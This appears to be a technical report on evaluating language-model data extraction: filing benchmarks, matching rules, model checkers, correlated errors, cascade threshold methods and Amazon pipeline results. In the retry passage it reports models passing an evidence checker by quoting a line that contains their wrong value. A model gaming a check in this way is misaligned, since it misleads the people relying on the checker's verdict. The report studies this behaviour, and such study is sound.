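### Figures from company filings

*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) tests whether small open models can extract figures from US company filings and prove where they found them. The test has 1,000 questions about 90 recent filings by 45 large companies. Its answer key comes from the machine-readable tags that companies attach to their published figures.

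Ten models, with 7 to 21 billion parameters, each received a question and three pages: the page with the answer, a neighbouring page and a random page. They had to return a value, its scale (such as millions), the page number and the exact line containing the figure, or return "not found". An automatic checker tested the evidence, and accuracy counts only correct answers whose evidence passed. Accuracy ranged from 17.1% for OLMo-3-7B to 82.7% for Qwen3.5-9B.

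| Type of question | Average of ten models | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Main statements, current period | 79% | 94% |
| Main statements, earlier period | 67% | 93% |
| Quarter or year to date | 72% | 96% |
| Tables in the notes | 67% | 88% |
| Business segments | 46% | 71% |
| Numbers in running text | 41% | 58% |
| Units and per-share figures | 50% | 79% |
| Figure not on the pages ("not found" is correct) | 93% | 99% |

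The checker rejected many wrong answers, but it passed 944 that gave a wrong value for an answerable question and 73 that gave a figure that was not on the pages. Together, these errors made up 16% of all the answers that passed. For Qwen3.5-9B, the share was about 5%.

Of the 944 answers, 57% had the right digits at the wrong scale or in the wrong unit. Another 30% came from the correct line but the wrong period or column, and 13% were for the wrong item. In one case, Qwen3.5-9B was asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the first nine months of 2025. The correct line contains four figures: (1,496), 636, (2,874) and 3,145. The model returned −2,874 instead of 3,145.

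Fixed rules in the grading code sorted the errors into categories, and nobody checked the results by hand. An AI assistant also did the quality control on the questions. For 30 questions, the page with the answer did not state the units, but excluding those questions only lowers the share of scale and unit errors from 57% to 54%.

### How a correct quote can support a wrong number

The checker misses scale errors because it checks only the digits. For example, the filing lists revenue of 4,812 under the words "in thousands", but the model returns the value 4,812, gives the scale as plain dollars and quotes the row "Revenue 4,812 4,650".

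| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the answer in the right format? | Yes |
| Was the cited page in the prompt? | Yes |
| Does the quoted line appear on that page, word for word? | Yes |
| Does the quoted line contain the value? | Yes |

The answer passes all four checks, and the pipeline stores $4,812 instead of $4,812,000. The checks don't catch the error because the scale is written elsewhere on the page, outside the quote. A figure from the wrong column also passes, because the quote contains all the figures in the row but not the dates in the header that tell them apart.

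Nandula suggests making the model also quote the column header and the statement of units, and checking how they relate to the figure. A company could also compare each figure with the previous year's, since revenue rarely changes by a factor of a thousand. This comparison would miss the error if the pipeline had misread both years the same way.

When an answer failed a check, the program told the model which one and gave it one more attempt. This raised accuracy by up to 3.9 points, but it never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed, and it significantly increased that number for four of the ten models. A model can pass the checks by finding a line that contains its wrong value. Of Phi-4's 177 retried answers, 16 became wrong answers that passed.

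Reasoning worked better. It reduced the number of wrong answers that passed for all five models with a reasoning mode, including a drop from 112 to 56 for gpt-oss-20b. However, the models generated 8 to 67 times as many tokens.

Qwen3.5-9B's overall accuracy fell from 82.7% to 74.6% with reasoning, mainly because it often ran out of tokens before answering. But the number of wrong answers that passed also fell, from 36 to 16. A program can detect an unfinished answer and send it back, so a company might reasonably prefer to use reasoning despite the lower accuracy.

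Models make further errors on questions that span several filings. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fin-RATE*, sorted the mistakes of 17 models on 7,500 questions into 13 types, including figures from the wrong year, facts attributed to the wrong company and invented trends. One model found the right percentages for 2022 and 2023, 70% and 65%, but swapped them, which reversed the trend. Even with the right passages in the prompt, no model correctly answered more than 44% of the questions comparing companies or years, while human experts correctly answered 83% and 86% respectively.

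### "Navy" or "navy blue"

Two different strings can both be right for a product attribute, which is rarely a problem with tagged financial figures. Suppose the answer key gives a kettle's colour as "navy" and the model returns "navy blue". The answer counts as wrong under exact matching, which usually ignores only differences in capitalisation and stray spaces, but right under fuzzy matching, which accepts strings that are similar enough.

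In *Beyond Exact Match*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) measured how much the choice of matching rule matters. They took 200 products from MAVE, a public set of 2.2 million labelled products, and extracted the brand, colour, size and material with two cheap models and four prompts. Their fuzzy rule slides the shorter string along the longer one to find the best overlap, and counts a similarity of at least 80 out of 100 as a match. "Navy" and "navy blue" score 100 because the longer string contains the shorter one.

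F1 combines the share of the model's values that are right with the share of the true values it finds. Switching from exact to fuzzy matching raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 from 0.50 to 0.62 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.51 to 0.62. Under fuzzy matching, the two models differed by only 0.005 on average, and the choice of prompt changed the score by at most 0.024.

Exact matching counted 50% of the 6,400 individual predictions as right, and fuzzy matching counted 62% of the same predictions as right. If one supplier quotes 62% and another quotes 50%, the difference may therefore come entirely from how they matched answers.

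The matching rule can also distort the choice of prompt. Adding three worked examples raised Gemini's F1 by 0.063 under exact matching but only 0.021 under fuzzy matching. Most of the apparent gain probably came from Gemini copying the answer key's style, such as writing "Queen" instead of "Queen size".

Dwivedi and Soni recommend fuzzy matching as the standard. They inspected 50 answers that only the fuzzy rule accepted and judged all of them correct. Their rule is too generous for many real fields, though, as some made-up pairs show:

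| Answer key | Model's answer | Exact rule | Fuzzy rule | Would a shopper agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | Navy blue | Wrong | Right (100) | Yes |
| Leather | Faux leather | Wrong | Right (100) | No |
| 67 oz | 7 oz | Wrong | Right (100) | No |
| 67 oz | 57 oz | Wrong | Right (80) | No |

The last two pass because "7 oz" is part of "67 oz", and "57 oz" differs from "67 oz" by one character in five. Under this rule, a pipeline could get full marks for tank capacity while misreading every tens digit.

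It is better to choose a matching rule for each field. ExtractBench uses exact matching for identifiers, a small tolerance for amounts and a comparison of meaning for names. Cleaning up the strings before comparing them also removes many false alarms. Chavan found 23 apparent content errors under exact matching, but 10 of them disappeared when punctuation was ignored, so that "TechCorp Inc" and "TechCorp Inc." counted as a match.

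The rule also has to suit how the data will be used. If a search filter matches only the exact string "Navy", a kettle stored as "navy blue" won't appear in the results, even though the colour is right. In that case, a fair test applies the pipeline's own clean-up rules to the model's answer, then checks that the result exactly matches the known answer. If people just read the value on a product page, "navy blue" is fine.

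### Why a score may not carry over to a company's own data

A benchmark's average depends on its mix of questions. Qwen3.5-9B scored 82.7% on the filings with each type of question weighted equally. Based on the same results, its average would be about 90% for a company that wants 90% current figures from the main statements and 10% numbers from running text, and about 65% for one that wants half segment figures and half numbers from text. A company can calculate the average for its own mix if the benchmark reports each type separately and its documents are similar to the company's.

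Test documents often differ from the ones a pipeline processes. VAREX has no handwriting or poor scans, and GPT-4o wrote the emails in LLMStructBench. Many tests also give the model the right page, whereas a pipeline may have to find it first. In Fin-RATE, Qwen3-235B answered 40% of single-passage questions correctly when the prompt contained the right passage. When a search step chose the passages, it answered at most 24% of a sample of those questions correctly.

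Labels also go out of date. A seller may change a jacket's lining from cotton to polyester after somebody has labelled the listing. If a company reuses last year's labels with this year's listings, it will count some correct answers as errors and some outdated answers as correct. A benchmark avoids this problem by saving the old text with the label, but its score is then little evidence of how well the pipeline handles new kinds of listing.

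The answer key can also be wrong from the start. Singh and colleagues estimate that about 3% of their text records still had errors after review, and they then corrected the ones they found. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the key, and the same model ranked first on audio. A model that helps write or check a key may have an advantage if it tends to give answers like those in the key, although none of these studies measured this.

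Errors in the answer key matter most when a model is nearly perfect. Barzelay and colleagues estimate that the key is wrong on about 1.5% of their fields, and they warn against reading much into differences of a point or less between the top models. With that many errors in the key, a model that is right on 99.5% of fields would score only about 98.0%, which is what Gemini 2.5 Pro scored. But when the researchers examined a sample of that model's errors, they attributed only 0.5 to 0.7 of the 2 points it lost to the key. Its true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.5%, or 5,000 to 15,000 wrong values in a million.

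## Experiments on second models that check or take over items

Format checks and quote checks miss many wrong values, so a company may add a second model to check the first one's output or to take over items where the first one's answers seem uncertain. In either role, the second model helps only if it is right on items that the first gets wrong.

### Does a later step notice a wrong value?

In a pipeline with several steps, a later model already reads the earlier model's output and might detect a value that looks odd. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine e-commerce workflows already in production. The models could call tools, programs that look up facts such as a customer's interests.

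The researchers replayed each workflow up to a chosen point and then gave the model one of three tool results: the correct value, a plausible wrong value, or an open failure such as an error message. The model then worked freely until it gave a final answer. In one example of a silent error, a user mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions a blockchain token, and the tool returns "blockchain" as the user's main interest instead of "local sports".

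They did this at 167 points with ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The table shows the range across models.

| Tool result | Tasks solved | Model noticed a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 71.6% to 82.7% | – |
| Open failure | 50.7% to 56.4% | 46.8% to 59.4% |
| Silently wrong value | 27.7% to 40.3% | 20.8% to 33.6% |

The drop in solved tasks is partly by design, because each task's answer depended on the corrupted value. The last column is more informative. Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, noticed only about a third of the silent errors. A model counted as noticing an error if it pointed out the problem and did something about it.

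Real pipelines may do worse, since recovery was easy in the test, where calling the tool again never returned the planted error. When a model noticed a problem, it succeeded in 66% of the runs where it called the tool again and 39% of the runs where it didn't. A pipeline step that only rewrites the text it receives has no tool to call again.

Models noticed 34% of wrong numbers but only 10% to 12% of wrong categories, such as one that was too broad or a close neighbour of the right one. A wrong category is noticeable only when compared with the rest of the record. This is a problem for pipelines that start by sorting each listing into a category, although the test had only 37 errors of this type.

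Zhang and colleagues also told three of the models to treat every tool result as possibly wrong and to consider checking it. All three noticed more errors but solved few extra tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved no more than before. Some models found the right value and then lost it, for example by replacing it with a rule of their own.

### Models as proofreaders

A model might do better if finding errors is its only job. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with FinED-Bench, a set of 973 financial documents, mostly in Chinese, with 4,123 planted errors. GPT-4o wrote the errors, and experts removed unsuitable ones. Some are obvious, such as the date April 31. Others require the reader to compare distant passages, such as when growth is 10.9% in the text but 5.7% in a table.

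GPT-4o scored highest among the nine general models and two finance models tested, with an overall F1 of 48%, compared with 64% for people. The table gives precision (the share of flags that were right) and recall (the share of errors found).

| Type of error | GPT-4o precision | GPT-4o recall | Human precision | Human recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 39% | 79% | 83% | 61% |
| Financial knowledge | 43% | 52% | 85% | 45% |
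| Reasoning across the document | 28% | 57% | 85% | 44% |

GPT-4o found more errors than people did, but most of its flags were wrong. In one case, it flagged "2025" as an impossible date. Some of the flags counted as wrong had found a real error but named the wrong type. Someone still has to read every flag. These documents had about four errors each, and in a pipeline where errors are rarer, an even smaller share of the flags would be right.

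F1 fell from 40% on documents of about 2,500 words to 17% on documents of about 50,000 words. The long documents were also different kinds of documents, such as company bylaws, so length may not be the only cause.

The tested models are now old. He and colleagues ran the GPT tests in May 2025. Newer models probably do better, partly because reasoning helped a lot. Qwen3-8B's overall F1 was 17% with reasoning turned off and 40% with it on. Training Qwen3-14B on similar planted errors also raised its F1 from 43% to 54%.

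### Why agreement between two models is weak evidence

Another way to check an answer is to give the same item to a second model and trust the answer if the two agree. How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If both are wrong on a share *p* of yes-or-no questions, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, then:

share of items on which both are wrong = *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*)

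*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured *r* for models that judged which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Using models from different companies made little difference. Across the six leading models tested, the correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models.

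The leading models' errors were much less correlated with those of five small open models (0.07), but the small models were right only 66% of the time. The table shows what each kind of checker would do for a model that is wrong on 8% of items, calculated with the formula and its extension to models with unequal error rates.

| Second model | Items on which the two disagree | First model's errors caught | Error rate where they agree |
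|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, independent errors | 15% | 92% | 0.8% |
| Equally good, correlation 0.56 | 6% | 40% | 5.1% |
| Wrong on 34% of items, correlation 0.07 | 35% | 55% | 5.5% |

Requiring agreement cuts the error rate from 8% to about 5%, given the measured correlation between errors. If the errors were independent, the rate would fall to under 1%. The weak model catches more of the errors than the strong one, but someone would have to review a third of all items to find them.

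Adding more models doesn't help much either. By the design-effect formula, three models with a correlation of 0.56 carry as much information as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent ones. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than a single model. Three independent models would have reached about 98%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the best single model beat the majority vote of its panel.

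The true correlation may be lower than 0.56, because good models are marked wrong together when a reference label is wrong. If 3% of the labels were wrong and the models' own errors were independent, the measured correlation would still be about 0.3. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels at random hardly changed the correlation among their open models, but those models make so many errors of their own that a few bad labels matter less. Shared difficulty does not seem to explain the result, since adjusting for how hard the small models found each item barely changed the correlation among the leading models.

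In extraction, unlike in yes-or-no judgements, two wrong models can give different values, and the program can then flag the item. But the models will still agree if both make the same systematic error, such as assuming that a cup is 8 ounces.

When two models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, pairs of models that were both wrong on a multiple-choice question with three wrong options picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a test where most questions had nine wrong options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

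How often two models make the same mistake depends heavily on which models are paired. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) looked at four pairs of models on hard science questions. Of the questions that at least one model got wrong, the share where both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2% to 47% across the pairs. A company could measure this share for its own two models on a few hundred items with known answers.

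### How a cascade works

A cascade saves money by having a cheap model handle most items and pass the uncertain ones to a stronger model, called the oracle model because the method treats its answers as correct. For example, a company that wants to know which of 100,000 reviews complain about a leak could have the cheap model label most of them and send only the uncertain ones to the oracle model.

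First, the cheap model answers for every review, and the program records a proxy score, usually the probability the model gave to its answer. The program then sends a sample of reviews to the oracle, compares the two models' answers at different scores, and picks a threshold. It keeps the cheap model's answers that score above the threshold and sends all the other reviews to the oracle.

The numbers below are made up, and the target is to match the oracle on 90% of all items.

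| Threshold | Items the cheap model keeps | Match with the oracle on those items | Match on all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 30% | 99% | 99.7% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 97% | 98.5% |
| 0.80 | 70% | 93% | 95.1% |
| 0.70 | 85% | 89% | 90.7% |
| 0.60 | 95% | 86% | 86.7% |

Escalated items match the oracle by definition, so if the cheap model keeps a share *k* of the items and matches the oracle on a share *q* of those, the overall match rate is 1 − *k*(1 − *q*). A threshold of 0.70 just meets the target and avoids 85% of the oracle calls, before subtracting the calls used for the sample.

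A cheap model's scores are rarely accurate as probabilities. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (Liskowski and Schmaus, 2026) notes that among items with a score of 0.7, the true share of positives can range from 40% to 95%, depending on the data. The program therefore needs a sample for each new task. If high-scoring answers are no more likely to be right than low-scoring ones, no threshold works and the program sends nearly every item to the oracle.

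### How SUPG chooses the threshold

The program estimates the match rates from a sample, so a bad threshold can look good by chance. SUPG, which predates the use of language models for this work, adds a safety margin. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran, 2025) explains that the user sets a target for either precision or recall, a maximum number of oracle calls, and a failure probability *δ*, such as 5%.

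SUPG samples items with high scores more often, in proportion to the square root of the score, and mixes in some items at random. For a precision target, it then calculates a lower bound for each possible threshold:

lower bound = *m* − *c* × *s*/√*n*

Here *m* is the precision among the *n* sampled items above the threshold, *s* is the standard deviation in that sample, and *c* grows as *δ* shrinks. SUPG picks the lowest threshold whose lower bound reaches the target. For a recall target, it raises the target slightly to allow for sampling error.

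The margin comes from the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples roughly follow a normal distribution. The guarantee therefore becomes exact only as the sample size approaches infinity. It can fail badly in small samples, especially when nearly all the answers are right.

For example, suppose the cheap model is right on 88% of the items above some threshold, just short of a 90% target, and the sample contains 20 of those items. The probability that all 20 are right is 0.88²⁰, or 7.8%. If they are, the sample's standard deviation is zero, so the margin is zero, the lower bound is 100% and the threshold passes. The chance of wrongly accepting the threshold therefore already exceeds a 5% failure probability. Raising the confidence level doesn't help, because the larger *c* is still multiplied by a standard deviation of zero.

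Zeighami and colleagues built a test to provoke such failures by relabelling 100 images as positives, including some with very low scores. In the worst case, SUPG missed its recall target in over 75% of runs, although the user had allowed it to miss in at most 10%.

### How BARGAIN chooses the threshold

BARGAIN, the method that Zeighami and colleagues propose, replaces the normal approximation with a betting test. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each sampled item that the cheap model will match the oracle. If *x* is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, *T* is the target and *b* is the size of the bet, each item multiplies the gambler's money by:

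1 + *b*(*x* − *T*)

With *T* = 0.9 and *b* = 1, a match multiplies the money by 1.1 and a mismatch multiplies it by 0.1. If the true match rate is 90% or lower, the gambler gains nothing on average, so the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. BARGAIN accepts a threshold once the money reaches 1/*δ*, which is $20 for a *δ* of 5%.

Twenty matches in a row give only $6.73, so the unlucky sample from the SUPG example would not pass. Passing with these bets takes 32 matches in a row. BARGAIN adjusts its bets to how much the earlier results varied, so a single mismatch doesn't necessarily make the test fail. The limit on false passes holds for any sample size, even if the program checks the result after every item.

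BARGAIN starts with the highest threshold and samples only items that score above it. If the threshold passes, BARGAIN tests the next one down, and it stops when a threshold seems unlikely to pass. It can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one it tests passes, so the total risk stays at *δ* however many thresholds it tries. Working downward also avoids oracle calls on low-scoring items that the cheap model will never keep.

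The user can set a target for accuracy, precision or recall. The basic accuracy test is stricter than it needs to be, because it requires the target match rate on the items the cheap model keeps, not on all items. In the leak example, it would reject the threshold of 0.70, and the lowest threshold it could accept would be 0.80.

Recall is harder to guarantee. Zeighami and colleagues prove that if positives are rare, any method that favours high-scoring items and always guarantees recall must have low precision. Their recall version therefore lets the user ignore positives in score ranges where they are very sparse. A company searching for banned products might not accept this, because the ignored positives could be the listings that the cheap model missed.

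### Measured savings

Zeighami and colleagues tested four tasks with GPT-4o-mini as the cheap model and GPT-4o as the oracle. The target was a 90% match with a failure probability of 10%. The table shows the share of oracle calls avoided.

| Task | SUPG | BARGAIN, one threshold | BARGAIN, one threshold per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game reviews | 3% | 42% | 37% |
| Court opinions | 24% | 48% | 59% |
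| Film scripts | 2% | 0% | 11% |
| Wikipedia discussions | 4% | 48% | 43% |

According to its abstract, BARGAIN reduces cost by up to 86% more than earlier work. This figure is relative to SUPG and doesn't mean that BARGAIN cuts the bill by 86%. Each task had at most 1,000 items, so the sample used up a good part of the possible savings. A pipeline with a million items might save more.

On four larger datasets with older kinds of models, BARGAIN avoided 76% to 99.9% of oracle calls by using a separate threshold for each answer. The results on three of these datasets are weak evidence of quality, because at most about 2% of the items were positive, so always answering "no" would have been about 98% accurate. For rare categories, a company should set targets for precision and recall rather than accuracy.

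*Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) compared four systems, BARGAIN, LOTUS, ScaleDoc and Task Cascade, on ten tasks with 254,369 documents in total. LOTUS is a data-processing system that uses SUPG's sampling and normal approximation. ScaleDoc trains a tiny model for each question, and Task Cascade has a language model write easier versions of the question. The target was a 95% match, with a failure probability of 5%. The results given here are for Qwen 3.5 9B as the cheap model and Qwen 3.6 27B as the oracle.

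| System | Oracle calls avoided | Match with the oracle | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOTUS | 83% | 97.1% | 982 of 1,000 |
| Task Cascade | 79% | 95.5% | 8 of 10 |
| ScaleDoc | 51% | 96.0% | 850 of 1,000 |
| BARGAIN | 49% | 98.6% | 988 of 1,000 |

Hou and colleagues also ran the oracle on every document and calculated, with hindsight, how many oracle calls the best possible thresholds would have avoided. With those thresholds, the shares of calls avoided by LOTUS and BARGAIN would have been within 2 percentage points of each other on every task. In practice, LOTUS avoided at least 10 points more than BARGAIN on every task, and over 40 points more on three. BARGAIN's cheap model was good enough, and most of the difference came from its conservative choice of thresholds.

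This seems to contradict the earlier study, in which BARGAIN easily beat SUPG, but both studies had to adapt the methods. Zeighami and colleagues applied SUPG's precision method to an accuracy target, which it was not designed for. Hou and colleagues gave LOTUS separate thresholds for "yes" and "no" but required BARGAIN to use equally strict thresholds for both. BARGAIN's own version with one threshold per answer might have saved more.

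On a set of contracts, LOTUS avoided 82% of oracle calls but missed the target in 13 of 100 runs, while BARGAIN avoided 11% and never missed. Hou and colleagues point to the long documents and difficult question. But the set was also the smallest, with 489 contracts and only about 49 labels, and the normal approximation should be weakest on small samples. On the eight tasks with about 10,000 documents or more, LOTUS met the target in every run.

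Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki (2026) propose an alternative to BARGAIN's caution in *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering*. They argue that existing methods add a similar safety margin to scores with many labels and scores with few. Their method adds a margin only where labels are scarce. It was 1.6 to 2 times as fast as the best earlier method and met a 90% target on 95% of the questions they tried.

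The possible savings depend heavily on how easy the items are. Hou and colleagues found that all four systems could have avoided over 95% of calls on the documents where the oracle was most confident, but none could have avoided more than 35% on those where it was least confident.

The percentage of oracle calls avoided is also higher than the percentage of money saved, because the cheap model still has to read every item. Hou and colleagues list input prices of $0.08 per million tokens for the cheap Qwen model and $0.29 for the oracle, so running the cheap model on every item costs 28% as much as sending every item to the oracle. Counting only input tokens, avoiding 83% of oracle calls would save about 56% of the bill, and avoiding 49% would save about 22%. Task Cascade cost 2.9 to 12.3 times as much as using the oracle for everything, mostly because of the cost of designing the cascade.

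### Cascades inside a database

Snowflake, which runs databases for other firms, lets customers put a model call inside an SQL query, for example to keep only the rows where a review mentions a leak. Liskowski and Schmaus, who work there, point out that SUPG needs every row's proxy score before it can start sampling. On a table with millions of rows, the user would wait for millions of model calls before seeing any result.

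Liskowski and Schmaus adapt SUPG to work on one batch of rows at a time. Their version, SUPG-IT, accepts rows above an upper threshold, rejects rows below a lower one and escalates the rest. It adjusts both thresholds as more oracle answers come in. In a job with 250,000 rows and batches of 4,096, the first results appear after about a sixtieth of the rows have been processed.

SUPG-IT is designed to meet both a precision and a recall target, but it still uses the normal approximation. If the two targets conflict, it merges the thresholds for that batch, stops escalating and relaxes both targets. A company that relies on the targets would want an alert when this happens.

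A second method, GAMCAL, gives no guarantee. It uses the oracle's answers to learn a curve that converts the cheap model's scores into realistic probabilities, and the user sets how to weigh quality against cost. Liskowski and Schmaus tested both methods on six datasets, with Llama 3.1 8B as the cheap model and Llama 3.3 70B as the oracle. To reach an F1 of 0.95 on reading-comprehension questions, GAMCAL escalated 29% of the rows, SUPG-IT 58% and a version of LOTUS's method 70%. On film reviews, where the cheap model did poorly, all three escalated 68% to 70%.

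### What a match with the oracle guarantees

All these targets measure agreement with the oracle model, whether or not the oracle is right. Kim and colleagues call this the standard convention in the field. Liskowski and Schmaus's F1 of 0.95, for example, means close agreement with Llama 3.3 70B.

Suppose a cascade matches the oracle on 90% of items, and the oracle is right on 95%. In the worst case, the 10% of items where the cascade differs from the oracle and the 5% where the oracle is wrong don't overlap, so only 85% of the final answers are right. With a match rate of *a* and an oracle accuracy of *b*, the cascade's accuracy can be as low as *a* + *b* − 1.

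The cascade's actual accuracy depends on how many of the oracle's errors it repeats. With 1,000 yes-or-no items, the oracle makes 50 errors and the cascade differs from it on 100 items. Where the cascade differs from a wrong oracle answer, the cascade is right, because there are only two possible answers.

| Oracle errors that survive | New errors by the cheap model | Total errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
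| 0 | 50 | 50 | 95% |
| 30 | 80 | 110 | 89% |
| 50 | 100 | 150 | 85% |

An oracle error stays in the output if the cheap model makes the same error or if the program escalates the item. Both are likely on difficult items, so the first row is too optimistic for most pipelines. However, cautious methods usually exceed their targets. In the study by Hou and colleagues, BARGAIN averaged a 98.6% match against a target of 95%. With an oracle that is right 95% of the time, that would mean at least 93.6% accuracy.

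To guarantee 90% accuracy with this oracle, a company would need a match target of 95%, which would mean escalating more items. It would also need to confirm that the oracle is right on 95% of the company's items, which it can do only with human labels. The guarantee also has a failure probability *δ* and covers only the collection that the program sampled, so a threshold chosen on Monday's listings comes with no guarantee for Tuesday's.

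A company could instead have people label the sample that sets the threshold. BARGAIN's betting test works with any right-or-wrong labels, so it could guarantee the true accuracy of the answers kept from the cheap model. Suppose the cheap model handles 70% of items with a guaranteed accuracy of 90%, and the oracle is right on 95% of the rest. The overall accuracy is then at least 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 95%, or 91.5%. But the escalated items are the hard ones, so the oracle is probably less accurate on them than on average, and people would need to check a sample of those as well.

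## What companies report from their own pipelines

A few companies have published results from their own pipelines, which process real listings, adverts and scanned documents. The table lists six of these pipelines.

| System | Volume | Main model | Who graded the outputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, product attributes | Over 30 million products | Qwen3-4B, trained for the task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (20,000 products) and people (500) | 85% correct |
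| Amazon, catalogue checks | 12,046 pairs of category and attribute | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Experts (13,725 values) | Finds 90% of wrong values |
| Amazon, search adverts | 150,000 headlines and descriptions | Claude Haiku | Human reviewers (all) | 97.2% accepted |
| OCBC, customer documents | Tens of thousands of pages a day | MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Analysts (120 documents) | 87% of fields correct |
| UK lender, bank transactions | Over 50 firms | FinBERT, trained for the task | Experts (a few firms) | 73% correct |
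| Microsoft, chat conversations | Hundreds of millions a week | GPT-4o mini and others | No grading reported | No error rate |

### Product attributes at Amazon

Vedula and colleagues break down the 15% of extracted values that fell short of "correct". Here are the LLM judge's verdicts, scaled to a million fields:

| Verdict | Share | In a million fields |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 52.4% | 524,000 |
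| Correctly left empty | 33.0% | 330,000 |
| Value with no clear support in the listing | 4.6% | 46,000 |
| Value missed | 3.5% | 35,000 |
| Wrong value | 1.7% | 17,000 |
| Format violation | Under 2% | Under 20,000 |
| Judge could not decide | 3% to 4% | 30,000 to 40,000 |

Unsupported values outnumber wrong ones, even excluding the half that the team considered reasonable inferences. Neither problem would show up in a count of completed items, since the pipeline produced attributes for 99.997% of products.

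Glavas and colleagues note from earlier research that a mistake in one field can lead to wrong values in later fields of the same answer. Amazon's method generates all of a product's values in parallel, so mistakes have less opportunity to spread this way.

Human graders also rated 85% of values correct, on 500 products, but they disagreed with the judge on 9% of values. If both rated the same values, the judge must have passed 4.5% that the graders marked wrong and rejected 4.5% that they marked correct. These disagreements would cancel out in the average, but the judge would still have passed 30% of the errors that people found (4.5 of every 15).

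Some of the errors people found involved quantities that appear only in the product photos. The model never receives the photos, so no change to the prompt would fix these errors.

Extracting data from 30 million products took 36 hours and cost about $5,000, compared with $63,000 for the large Claude model that supplied the training answers. Careful human grading probably costs more than the extraction.

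### Checking values already in the catalogue

Amazon also uses models to find mistakes in the values stored in its product catalogue. According to Amazon Science's *Using LLMs to improve Amazon product listings*, this extends quality control to parts of the catalogue that were previously too expensive to check.

Satyadharma, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2025), in *Auto prompting without training labels*, had models compare a stored value with the rest of the listing. For example, if a jacket is described as keeping the wearer dry in heavy downpours, the stored value "water-resistant" is wrong, because water-resistant materials only keep out light rain.

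The same attribute can mean different things in different categories. A model given a general prompt rejected "rubber" as the base material of a wooden walking stick, but in this catalogue the base is the tip that touches the ground, so "rubber" was right. The team estimated that experts would need over 3,000 working days to write separate instructions for every category-attribute pair.

People wrote six example instructions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rest in two rounds. In the first round, it used the six examples and Amazon's own definitions to write instructions for each attribute in six categories. In the second, it used the first round's instructions as examples to write instructions for all 12,046 category-attribute pairs. The paper calls this chain of prompt-writing steps a cascade, though it has no oracle model.

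Experts then labelled 13,725 values, 1,577 of which were wrong. Four models tried to find the wrong ones using the generated instructions:

| Model | Wrong values found | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90% | 92% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 88% | 66% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69% | 81% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53% | 70% |

These results are for English. In Spanish, German, Italian and French, Mixtral 8x22B found only 22% to 31% of the wrong values. The team tested only the two Mixtral models in those languages, so Claude's results there are unknown.

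Claude's true error rate is also hard to determine for English. Its scores imply that it disagreed with about 277 of the experts' labels. The team used a blind audit to ensure that the labels were at least 98% accurate, but that still allows about 275 wrong labels. In principle, nearly all of Claude's apparent mistakes could be labeling errors, and Claude could also have been wrong on some items where it agreed with the labels.

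In the test set, 11.5% of values were wrong, and 92% of Claude's flags were right. If only 2% of values in a live catalogue were wrong, and Claude flagged wrong and correct values at the same rates as in the test, about 65% of its flags would be right.

The definition of "correct" matters even more. This check accepts any value that the listing doesn't contradict. If a coffee maker's listing never mentions pump pressure, a value of 15 bars would pass, although the attribute study would count it as unsupported. A company that relied on the catalogue check alone would therefore miss many invented values.

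### A million adverts

*LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon system that writes search-engine adverts. For each of 10,000 search keywords, the system looked up matching products and had Claude Haiku write 12 headlines and three descriptions. Human reviewers accepted 97.21% of the 150,000 texts.

At that rate, reviewers would reject about 27,900 texts in a million, for these reasons:

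| Reason | Meaning | Share of rejections | In a million texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not relevant | Promotes a different product or feature | 48.6% | 13,570 |
| Too specific | Covers only part of what the shopper searched for | 22.5% | 6,270 |
| Overclaim | Exaggerates the product's benefits | 13.9% | 3,880 |
| Mentions sales | Refers to discounts or promotions | 7.1% | 1,980 |
| Bias | Narrows the audience, as in "birthday gifts for kids" for a search for birthday gifts | 6.0% | 1,660 |
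| Too creative | Too abstract to be clear | 1.7% | 490 |
| Other | Vague or incomplete | 0.1% | 40 |

But the reviewers also made mistakes. When the team checked a sample of their decisions, 3% of the acceptances and 29% of the rejections were wrong. Weighted by how common each decision was, this gives an overall reviewer error rate of 3.71%. Applying the two rates to a million texts gives:

| | Good text | Bad text | Total |
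|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 942,900 | 29,200 | 972,100 |
| Rejected | 8,100 | 19,800 | 27,900 |
| Total | 951,000 | 49,000 | 1,000,000 |

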